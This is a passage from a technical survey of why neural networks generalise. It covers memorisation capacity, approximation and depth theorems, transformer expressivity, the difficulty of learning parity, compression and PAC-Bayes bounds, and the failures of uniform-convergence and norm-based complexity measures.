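Estimates of capacity also differ in which parameters they count. Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width. This seems to contradict the other results, but each entity in their data has its own row in an embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, so the table grows with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the network had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it. Counting all of them gives about 2.2 bits per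 parameter, and the total number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

No single number of bits per parameter applies to all networks, but the finding that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters has held up fairly well. It also roughly fits image classifiers. Attri and Guth found that the width needed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels grew as about the 0.4th power of the number of images. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the number needed grew as about the 0.8th power of the number of images.

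Larger models also memorise faster, which capacity alone does not explain. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training strings halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, and their largest one-layer model learned some of the new strings after seeing them once. The attention layers had learned a general way to tell strings apart, which the feedforward layers could reuse to store new ones.

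A model may also be unable to use what it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when each biography appears in only one wording, a model can learn it word for word but answer almost no questions about it, even after further training on question answering. The model can answer such questions when each biography appears in several wordings.

### What the theorems prove

Universal approximation is the best-known result about what networks can represent. In 1989, George Cybenko proved that one hidden layer of S-shaped units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, such as a cube, as closely as one likes. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) surveys this result and later work showing that any continuous, non-polynomial activation function also works.

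The proof is simple for one input between 0 and 1 and units whose output switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold. If the function changes at a rate of at most $C$, we can divide the interval into $m = \lceil C/\epsilon \rceil$ equal steps. One unit switches on at the start of each step and adds the amount by which the function has changed since the start of the previous step. Within a step the function changes by at most $C/m \le \epsilon$, so the network's output is off by at most $\epsilon$. With $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this takes 100 units.

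With $d$ inputs, a similar construction divides the space into small cells of side $\delta$ and needs about $(1/\delta)^d$ units. For the 2,352 pixel values of a cropped CIFAR-10 image and cells of side 0.1, that is $10^{2352}$ units. Some classes of functions need far fewer units. In 1993, Andrew Barron described a class for which the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ units, whatever the number of inputs. Universal approximation cannot explain why neural networks work well, because polynomials can also approximate every continuous function. It also gives no guarantee about a network fitted to a finite set of examples.

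Depth-separation theorems show that some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. Consider the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$t(x) = 2\max\{0, x\} - 4\max\{0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}\}.$$

Two ReLU units can compute the tent function $t$, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls in a straight line back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying $t$ to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. After 20 applications, which take 40 units, the graph has $2^{20}$ straight pieces, about a million. A network with a single hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units has at most $m+1$ pieces, so it needs about a million units to match this.

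Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, turned this idea into a general theorem. For every $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a similar gap between networks with one and two hidden layers. Their example is a function of $d$ inputs that a small network with two hidden layers can compute, but that a network with one can approximate only if its width is exponential in $d$.

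Both theorems use specially designed functions, but depth can also help with ordinary smooth ones. Bartlett and colleagues cite a proof that, to approximate a sufficiently curved smooth function to accuracy $\epsilon$, a network of fixed depth needs a number of weights proportional to $1/\epsilon$, while a deeper one needs only a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. These results don't establish that training benefits from the extra depth. When Basareh and colleagues added layers at a fixed width and training budget, the number of facts the model could learn grew more slowly than the number of layers.

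The VC dimension limits how many arbitrary labels a network can fit, but this limit is far above what trained networks reach. Telgarsky used the VC dimension to prove that, with enough data points, every setting of a network's parameters gets at least a quarter of random two-way labels wrong. For the fully connected network with three hidden layers in the random-label experiment, this result requires about 6 billion points. At the rates measured in transformers, a network of that size could store at most a few million labels.

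Some memorisation theorems imply even higher capacities. In Vardi and colleagues' result for ReLU networks, and in one for transformers that Basareh and colleagues cite, the number of parameters needed grows as the square root of the number of examples, ignoring logarithms. A thousand parameters could then memorise a million random two-way labels, but each parameter would have to hold a thousand bits, and real parameters have 16 or 32.

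### What a transformer can compute

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analysed this limit for transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reproduce one pass through such a transformer, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits cannot track the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements. If they are right, such a transformer cannot do it in one pass either.

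Transformers can solve more problems if they write down intermediate results and read them back, as reasoning models do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any machine with a finite memory in a number of steps proportional to the input length, which covers the problem of the five objects. With a polynomial number of steps, and some assumptions about the architecture, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

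The one-pass limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, so a particular model may still handle every list up to some length. The positive results prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on examples would find them.

### Easy to represent, hard to learn

Parity shows how far apart representing and learning can be. Choose a secret subset $S$ of $d$ input bits, and label each input 1 if an odd number of the bits in $S$ are on and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is the number of those bits that are on, the label is

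$$\max\{0,s\} - 2\max\{0,s-1\} + 2\max\{0,s-2\} - \cdots$$

with one ReLU unit for each bit in $S$. The data are not the obstacle either. Slightly more than $d$ random examples usually determine $S$, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations modulo 2.

Gradient descent struggles because the gradient contains almost no information about $S$. Let the labels be $p_S(x) = \pm 1$. With squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on $S$ is the average of $p_S(x)\,g(x)$ over inputs, where $g$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one parameter. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of these averages, summed over all $2^d$ subsets, therefore total at most the average of $g^2$. For a typical subset, the square is at most about $2^{-d}$ times the average of $g^2$. With 100 bits, the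 useful part of the gradient is around $10^{-15}$ of the typical size of $g$, and the randomness of any feasible batch of examples hides it.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah (2017) gave this argument in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* and found that training stopped making progress at around 30 bits. The difficulty depends on the number of possible subsets. If $S$ is known to contain three of 100 bits, there are only 161,700 candidates. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that SGD can learn such sparse parities.

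Even when SGD can find a good solution, whether it does can depend on the training settings. Basareh and colleagues trained transformers on symmetric facts, where "A is a sibling of B" implies "B is a sibling of A", so a model that uses the symmetry has less to store. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, these facts needed as wide a network as unrelated ones. When they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, a narrower network was enough.

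### When accuracy requires memorisation

Memorising individual examples can improve predictions on new ones, as Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Real data often have a long tail, with a few common types of example and many rare ones. Many of the rare types appear only once in the training set. A learner cannot distinguish the single example of a rare type from an error, so if it does not fit single examples, it will get new members of the rare types wrong.

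Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and half of all data belong to $n/2$ rare types, each with a frequency of $1/n$. The chance that a given rare type appears exactly once in training is about $1/e$, or 37%, so types seen exactly once make up about 18% of new examples. If there are many classes and the other types don't help predict the labels of these new examples, a learner that ignores single training examples gets nearly all of them wrong. Also fitting a few mislabelled training examples adds few errors, provided that each affects only inputs very similar to it.

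Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined memorisation of an example as how much more likely a network is to label it correctly when it is in the training set than when it is left out. To estimate this, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, removing the highly memorised images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. They also found memorised training images that improved accuracy on particular test images, and many of these pairs looked very similar.

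These results support Feldman's argument for those data sets, but the experiments in which Becker and colleagues penalised memorisation suggest that its benefit depends on how many examples each class has.

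## Bounds that certify a trained network

A trained network may contain much less information than its capacity allows. Inception's parameters take up 6.6 megabytes. If a file of a few kilobytes could reproduce its predictions, training would in effect have chosen from a much smaller set of functions. Bounds based on this idea gave the first informative guarantees for networks with more parameters than training examples, but most of them certify a compressed or randomised copy of the network rather than the network in use.

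### Giving each function its own margin

The finite-class proof uses the same margin between training error and true error for every function. The countable-hypothesis bound, which Wilson relies on, gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, fixed before seeing the data, and allows smaller margins for functions with larger weights. It works for any class whose members we can list, such as all possible computer files.

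By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error of a fixed $h$ exceeds its error on $n$ training examples by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Choose a separate margin $t(h)$ for each function so that

$$e^{-2n\,t(h)^2} = P(h)\,\delta.$$

The chance that at least one function exceeds its margin is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most $\delta$ because the weights add up to at most 1. Solving for $t(h)$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ at once,

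$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Equal weights of $1/|\mathcal{H}|$ give a one-sided version of the finite-class bound. The weights are called a prior, but Wilson stresses that they need not describe anyone's beliefs or be used in training. A poor choice of weights only makes the bound looser.

### From file size to error bound

Any compression scheme defines a prior. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) gave each model that compresses to $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on $\ell$. Without this factor, the $2^\ell$ possible files of a single length would use up all the weight. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the weight equally among all lengths up to $2^{72}$ bits, which has the same effect on the bound as making every file 72 bits longer.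 In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) chose a factor that adds only about $2\log_2 \ell$ bits.

Suppose that a classifier trained on 50,000 images compresses to 10,000 bits, or about 1.2 kilobytes. The length factor adds 27 bits, so at 95% confidence the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}027 \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 0.26.$$

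If the classifier mislabels 5% of its training images, its true error is at most 31%. The architecture and the decompression program add nothing to the file if the researcher fixes them before seeing the data. Choices made afterwards make the file longer. For example, picking the best of eight settings adds 3 bits.

The size of the smallest possible file is set by the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate this length in general, but the size of any file that reproduces the function gives an upper limit on it, and the bound still holds when that limit replaces the exact length.

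Lotfi and colleagues also explain why a network that fits random labels can't have a small file. Anyone with the images could run the network to recover the labels, so its file is a compressed copy of the labels. There are only enough short files to cover a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. The chance that random labels can be compressed by $c$ bits or more is at most $2^{1-c}$, which for 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. A file as large as the random CIFAR-10 labels, about 166,000 bits, gives a limit of 1.07 on the gap, which is vacuous.

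### PAC-Bayes

If many models perform equally well, we don't need to specify exactly which one we have, and this saves bits. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, take advantage of this by covering a probability distribution $Q$ over models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In one version, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

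The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models drawn from $Q$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the resulting bound is close to the countable-hypothesis bound. If $Q$ is spread evenly over $2^{2000}$ files of 10,000 bits each, the divergence corresponds to about 8,000 bits, and the limit in the worked example falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

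The guarantee bounds the average error of models drawn from $Q$, so it applies to a randomised classifier that draws a new model from $Q$ for each prediction.

### Certificates for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied PAC-Bayes to networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of parameters. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They then added random noise to each weight and used gradient descent to minimise the bound by adjusting the weights and the amount of noise. The prior was also a distribution over weights, centred on the network's initial weights. More noise lowers the KL divergence from this prior, up to a point, but can raise the training error.

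| Hidden layers and labels | Parameters | KL divergence, in bits | Test error of randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 7,400 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 12,300 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| one layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 290,000 | 50.3% | vacuous |

For six networks trained on true labels, the bounds on error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, several times the real error but well below the 50% error expected from guessing. The bounds do not apply to the original networks without noise, which had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%. Dziugaite and Roy interpret the result as evidence that SGD had found solutions surrounded by a large region of other solutions that are nearly as good.

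Zhou and colleagues obtained the first informative bound for ImageNet by removing weights from a trained network, rounding the rest, and measuring the size of the result. They guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%, which is only slightly better than the 99.9% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but earlier bounds for networks of this kind exceeded 100% by orders of magnitude.

Lotfi and colleagues made the files much smaller by restricting training. They write the network's parameters as $\theta = \theta_0 + Aw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and $w$ is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only $w$. A random seed, fixed in advance, regenerates $\theta_0$ and $A$, so the file has to store only $w$. For CIFAR-10, $w$ had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values, and the file was 1.2 kilobytes. The table gives their bounds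 in per cent. FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Data set | Error from guessing | Bound, prior fixed before training | Bound, prior fitted to part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The results in the last column explain little, although they look far more impressive. To get the 16.6% for CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 80% of the training images, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound on the remaining 20%. They got the best result when they left the network unchanged in the second stage. As they point out, the calculation is then almost the same as measuring the error on held-out images and adding a margin for chance. It certifies an uncompressed network, which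 any validation set would also do.

The bound of 58.2% covers everything the network learned from the data. The compressed file is about as large as the one in the worked example, where the gap between training and test error was at most 26 points. The compressed network must therefore have mislabelled roughly a third of its training images. Inception made no training errors and mislabelled 14% of the test images, so the bound applies to a much worse classifier than the networks whose generalisation it is supposed to explain.

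### Certificates for language models

Language models raise two further difficulties. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. It also requires a loss with a fixed maximum, but a model's loss in bits has no maximum because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Mixing each prediction with a small share of the uniform distribution solves the second problem. If a tenth of every prediction is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, no token has a probability below one in 500,000, and the loss is at most 19 bits.

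Wilson recounts that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues adapted the bounds to language models in two 2024 papers, and that Marc Finzi and colleagues followed in 2025 with *Larger language models provably generalize better*. These papers include informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. The bounds apply to how well a model predicts text from the same source as its training data, not to whether its answers are true or useful.

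Researchers disagree about which models the guarantees cover. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that the 2024 bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 apply to copies altered by rounding, fine-tuning and compression. Nothing in general limits how much a copy can differ from the original, so a tight bound for one may not be informative about the other. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the latest language-model bounds are not compression bounds. Part of this dispute may be about terminology, because Wilson uses "compression bound" only for bounds on models reduced to fewer dimensions, which would exclude a model whose parameters are only rounded.

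### Bounds from learned features

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) derives a bound for the trained weights themselves, so it doesn't need altered copies of them. "Pointwise" means that each trained network has its own measure of complexity. The countable-hypothesis bound also has a separate measure for each network, but it uses the prior weight of one exact function. Li and Xu use the total prior weight of all functions that behave almost like the trained one, so their method also works when the parameters are continuous.

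For a fully connected network, they show that this complexity depends on how many directions the data occupy inside the network. Let layer $l$ have $d_l$ units, and let $r_{l-1}$ be the effective dimension of the features that enter it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l + d_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}}.$$

The effective dimension is a smoothed count of the directions in which features vary. A common version sums $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$, which measure how strongly the features vary in each direction. With $\alpha = 1$ and eigenvalues of 99, 99 and 0.01, the effective dimension is about 2. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, but if the incoming features occupy only five directions, the layer adds just 10,000 to the sum.

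In Li and Xu's experiments, training reduced the effective dimension, and larger networks had lower total complexity. This is promising because many older bounds get worse as networks grow. But their unconditional theorem uses features of the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. A second theorem needs only the training set, but it assumes that the main feature directions in the sample match those in the distribution closely enough. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this assumption.

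### Wilson's case against rethinking generalisation

Wilson argues that large networks seemed mysterious because researchers relied on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, even though the countable-hypothesis bound and PAC-Bayes had been available for decades. He recommends a *soft inductive bias*, meaning a preference for simpler solutions that does not rule out the others.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$. If $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on $x$ and 32,768 on $x^{15}$. When the data lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is that line, but the model can still use the higher terms if the data require them. Wilson compared ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalised one of degree 15, on three problems and with various amounts of data.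 The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others every time. With degree 150, it could fit both simple patterns and pure noise.

Other kinds of model also behave this way. Wilson fitted a Gaussian process, a much older method that predicts from similarity to the training examples, to CIFAR-10 with some of the labels altered. It fitted every label, and its accuracy on new images fell gradually as he altered more labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski make the same point about decision trees, which sort examples by a series of questions about their features. Nobody finds it mysterious that a tree can memorise random labels but has to grow larger to do so than to fit real ones.

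Unlike VC dimension, compression bounds also distinguish real labels from random ones. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound on the error rose to 100%. They also compared a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with 500,000 parameters. On normal images, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. When the pixels were shuffled, so that nearby pixels were no longer related, it had the worse bound. The bounds therefore depend on how well the architecture suits the data, which a parameter count does not measure.

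Wilson uses Kolmogorov complexity to explain why one kind of model works on so many problems. He cites Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that neural networks, especially large transformers, favour functions of low complexity, and that real data tend to have low complexity too. Larger language models generated simpler sequences than smaller ones. Even convolutional networks designed for images had a bias that was provably useful for tables of data.

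Lotfi and colleagues' measurements support the claim about data. The CIFAR-10 labels take up 20.3 kilobytes, but given the images, they can be recovered from the best model and a list of corrections to its predictions, which together take up 8.6 kilobytes. Any fixed compression scheme can shrink fewer than one in $2^{95{,}000}$ of the possible labellings that far. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all labellings, almost all of which have no pattern, so they do not rule out one learner doing well on most of the problems people care about.

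A network's simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Wilson points out that changing the language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translating program, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. For CIFAR-10, however, the whole model file takes 1.2 kilobytes, so a few kilobytes is not negligible. Lotfi and colleagues fixed their coding scheme in advance, so the bound is still valid, but the network is simple only relative to that scheme.

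### What a small file leaves unexplained

Wilson is right that the random-label experiment did not refute all of learning theory. His stronger claim, that the older tools explain why large networks generalise, has less support. He cites the 16.6% bound as a sign of how tight the theory can be, although it comes almost entirely from held-out data. He also cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022) for bounds that become tighter as models grow. In their main test of model size, though, the best bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training images, and wider networks had larger files and looser bounds. They did find a bound that improved again with width when they fixed the length of $w$ and added label noise. They list it as a limitation that their bounds favour small models, since larger networks tend to generalise better in practice.

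Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the terms of Lotfi and colleagues' bounds separately to find what made the bounds tight. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the KL divergence hardly changed. They conclude that the bound mainly measures how well the network was compressed, not what makes the original network generalise. The divergence may have stayed flat partly because a list $w$ of fixed length produces a file of nearly fixed size. The large training error is a more serious problem for using the bound to explain generalisation, because ordinary networks generalise while making almost no training errors.

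Even a much tighter bound would show only that a solution must generalise if it compresses to a small file and makes few training errors. It would not explain why training finds such a solution when the same network could memorise the labels, or why real data allow one to exist. We can also compute the bound only after training is over.

Wilson argues that solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights are easier to compress, and that in large networks they take up far more of the parameter space than solutions that overfit, so almost any search would find one. In support, Lotfi and colleagues got similar bounds for SGD and for gradient descent on the whole training set at once (11.6% and 11.2% on MNIST, and 74.7% and 75.3% for a larger network on CIFAR-10). The randomness of SGD therefore seems unnecessary for these guarantees. However, both methods follow gradients, so the comparison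 cannot show that the volume of good solutions is what matters. Researchers have tested that idea more directly by drawing networks at random.

Wilson himself says that deep learning is not fully understood, and he names several open questions:

- **Size and simplicity.** Why do larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions? He suggests that the volume of such solutions grows with the number of parameters, but calls the question open.
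- **Learned similarity.** Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle can differ in almost every pixel, yet a network can learn to represent them alike. It can then predict angles far from any in its training set. Other methods can learn similarity too, and it is unclear why neural networks do it so efficiently for images, sound and text.
- **Learning across domains.** A language model trained only to continue text can forecast a numerical series from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Wilson thinks a shared preference for simplicity is part of the reason, but he considers the breadth of this ability unprecedented.
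- **Connected solutions.** Networks trained from different starting points end up with different parameters, but researchers have found simple paths between them along which the training loss stays close to zero. Networks along a path make different predictions on new examples, so they are not the same function written in different ways.
- **Better priors.** Which priors would give tighter bounds and describe the behaviour of real networks more closely?

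## Where bounds and complexity measures fail

Many bounds for neural networks depend on the size of the trained weights. Such a bound could be far too large and still be informative if it fell whenever generalisation improved. Tests on thousands of networks found that many of these bounds do not, and that some rise instead. Researchers have also proved that certain kinds of bound cannot be tight without assumptions about the data or the training algorithm.

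### Bounds that grow with the training set

Leaving out factors for depth, width and the size of the inputs, a typical norm-based bound limits the gap to about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\;\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_L\|\times \text{distance}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. The spectral norm $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $k$ can stretch a vector. The distance is how far training moved the weights from their starting values, relative to the size of the weights. The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the correct class outscores every other class on nearly all training examples.

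The $\sqrt{n}$ should make the bound fall as data are added, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that it can rise. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST using SGD with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60%. The bounds grew because the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms increased roughly in proportion to $n$.

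The bounds' growth was less severe when SGD used larger batches, so it depends on the training settings. But a bound that worsens as the network improves cannot explain the improvement.

### A classifier that fails on reversed noise

Nagarajan and Kolter used a linear classifier to trace the problem to uniform convergence itself. In a simplified version of their example, each input has one signal coordinate, equal to $2y/\sqrt{n}$ for a label $y$ of 1 or −1, and $D$ noise coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with variance $32/D$. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which gives $w = \sum_i y_i x_i$. The classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, so it is right when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive.

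The signal weight is $2\sqrt{n}$, so the signal always adds $2\sqrt{n} \times 2/\sqrt{n} = 4$ to this score. The noise weights are a sum of the training examples' noise. On a new input, whose noise is unrelated, they add a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. On a training input, they also add the squared length of that input's noise, which is about 32. With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates, the standard deviation is 1, and the scores are as follows.

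| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier gets about 3 in 100,000 new examples wrong, but it misclassifies every training example once the signs of the noise coordinates are flipped. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the flipped data set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

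This makes a two-sided guarantee, which limits the absolute difference between training and true error, almost useless. Such a guarantee may leave out a small share of unlucky data sets, but they must be the same ones for every function. Suppose it leaves out a quarter. The chance that it leaves out either a random data set or its reversal is then at most a half, so it must cover some data set together with its reversal. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near 0 but misclassifies every example in the reversal, so the guarantee's limit on the gap must be close to 1.

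Shrinking the hypothesis class does not help, because the argument already uses only classifiers that the training algorithm produces, all of which have tiny true errors. Giving each classifier its own bound does not help either if the bounds are two-sided.

The failure is in the harmless direction, because the classifier's error on the reversed data is higher than its true error. The theorem therefore does not rule out a guarantee that limits only how far the true error can exceed the measured error. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this, but point out that existing techniques bound both directions, and show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

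### The same failure in a neural network

Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to separate two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. As the number of training points $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The new set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it, even when it contained about 60,000 points.

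The network's decision boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere, but it bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point of the other class. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities that depend on the training set. Compressing a network or adding noise to its weights may remove these irregularities, which would explain why bounds for networks altered in these ways can be informative.

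Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), for example, describes it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. The proof covers particular examples, and the extension to deep networks is a conjecture. The proof also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

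### Uniform convergence for a nearby classifier

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained classifier $h$ with a surrogate $Q$, a similar classifier that depends less on the details of the training set, and split the gap into three terms:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h) = \underbrace{[L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(Q)]}_{\text{change in true error}} + \underbrace{[L_{\mathcal{D}}(Q) - L_S(Q)]}_{\text{gap of the surrogate}} + \underbrace{[L_S(Q) - L_S(h)]}_{\text{change in training error}}.$$

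Uniform convergence has to hold only for the class of surrogates, and other arguments can handle the changes in error.

In their example, inputs have, say, 100 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half the bits are on. The classifier is right everywhere except on the opposites of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped. After training on 1,000 examples, it is wrong on at most 1,000 of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs, but it gets every input wrong in a data set made up of those opposites, so uniform convergence breaks down as before. The surrogate discards the first 20 bits of every training input and fills them in at random for each prediction. Its average true error is the same as the classifier's, but it gets an opposite wrong only about once in a million predictions. With these numbers, the bound of Negrea and colleagues limits the average gap to 1.4%.

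They also analyse linear regression with noisy labels, where the surrogate is the model that training on the same inputs without the noise would have produced. In both examples they had formulas for the data and the trained model, so they could work out what information to leave out of the surrogate. For an ordinary deep network, a compressed or randomised copy could serve as the surrogate, but Than and Phan's objection to bounds on altered copies would apply.

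Other approaches avoid uniform convergence and follow the training process. One is Chatterjee and Zielinski's account of aligned gradients, which relies on stability. Another is *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026), which tracks how training changes a network's outputs. Litman and Guo prove that if training never reduces some component of the error on the training set, that component has no effect on test predictions. When SGD does fit noise, the random updates the noise causes partly cancel from batch to batch, while patterns shared across examples cause updates in the same direction each time. The theory allows the network's features to change during training, but its central quantities depend on the path that training took, so it is better suited to describing a training run than to predicting one.

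### Ranking thousands of networks

A complexity measure might predict which networks generalise even if it gives no useful bound. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and three values for each of seven settings, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained every network to about the same low training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

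They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation. A good measure should be higher for whichever network in a pair has the larger generalisation gap. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1.

A high overall score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that perfectly reflected depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the scores over the seven settings, which lowers the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

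| Measure | Overall | Average over settings | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
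| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The spectral-norm bound put about 77% of all pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation was negative for all seven settings. More dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap but made the norms larger. Deeper networks also had smaller gaps, although they had more parameters.

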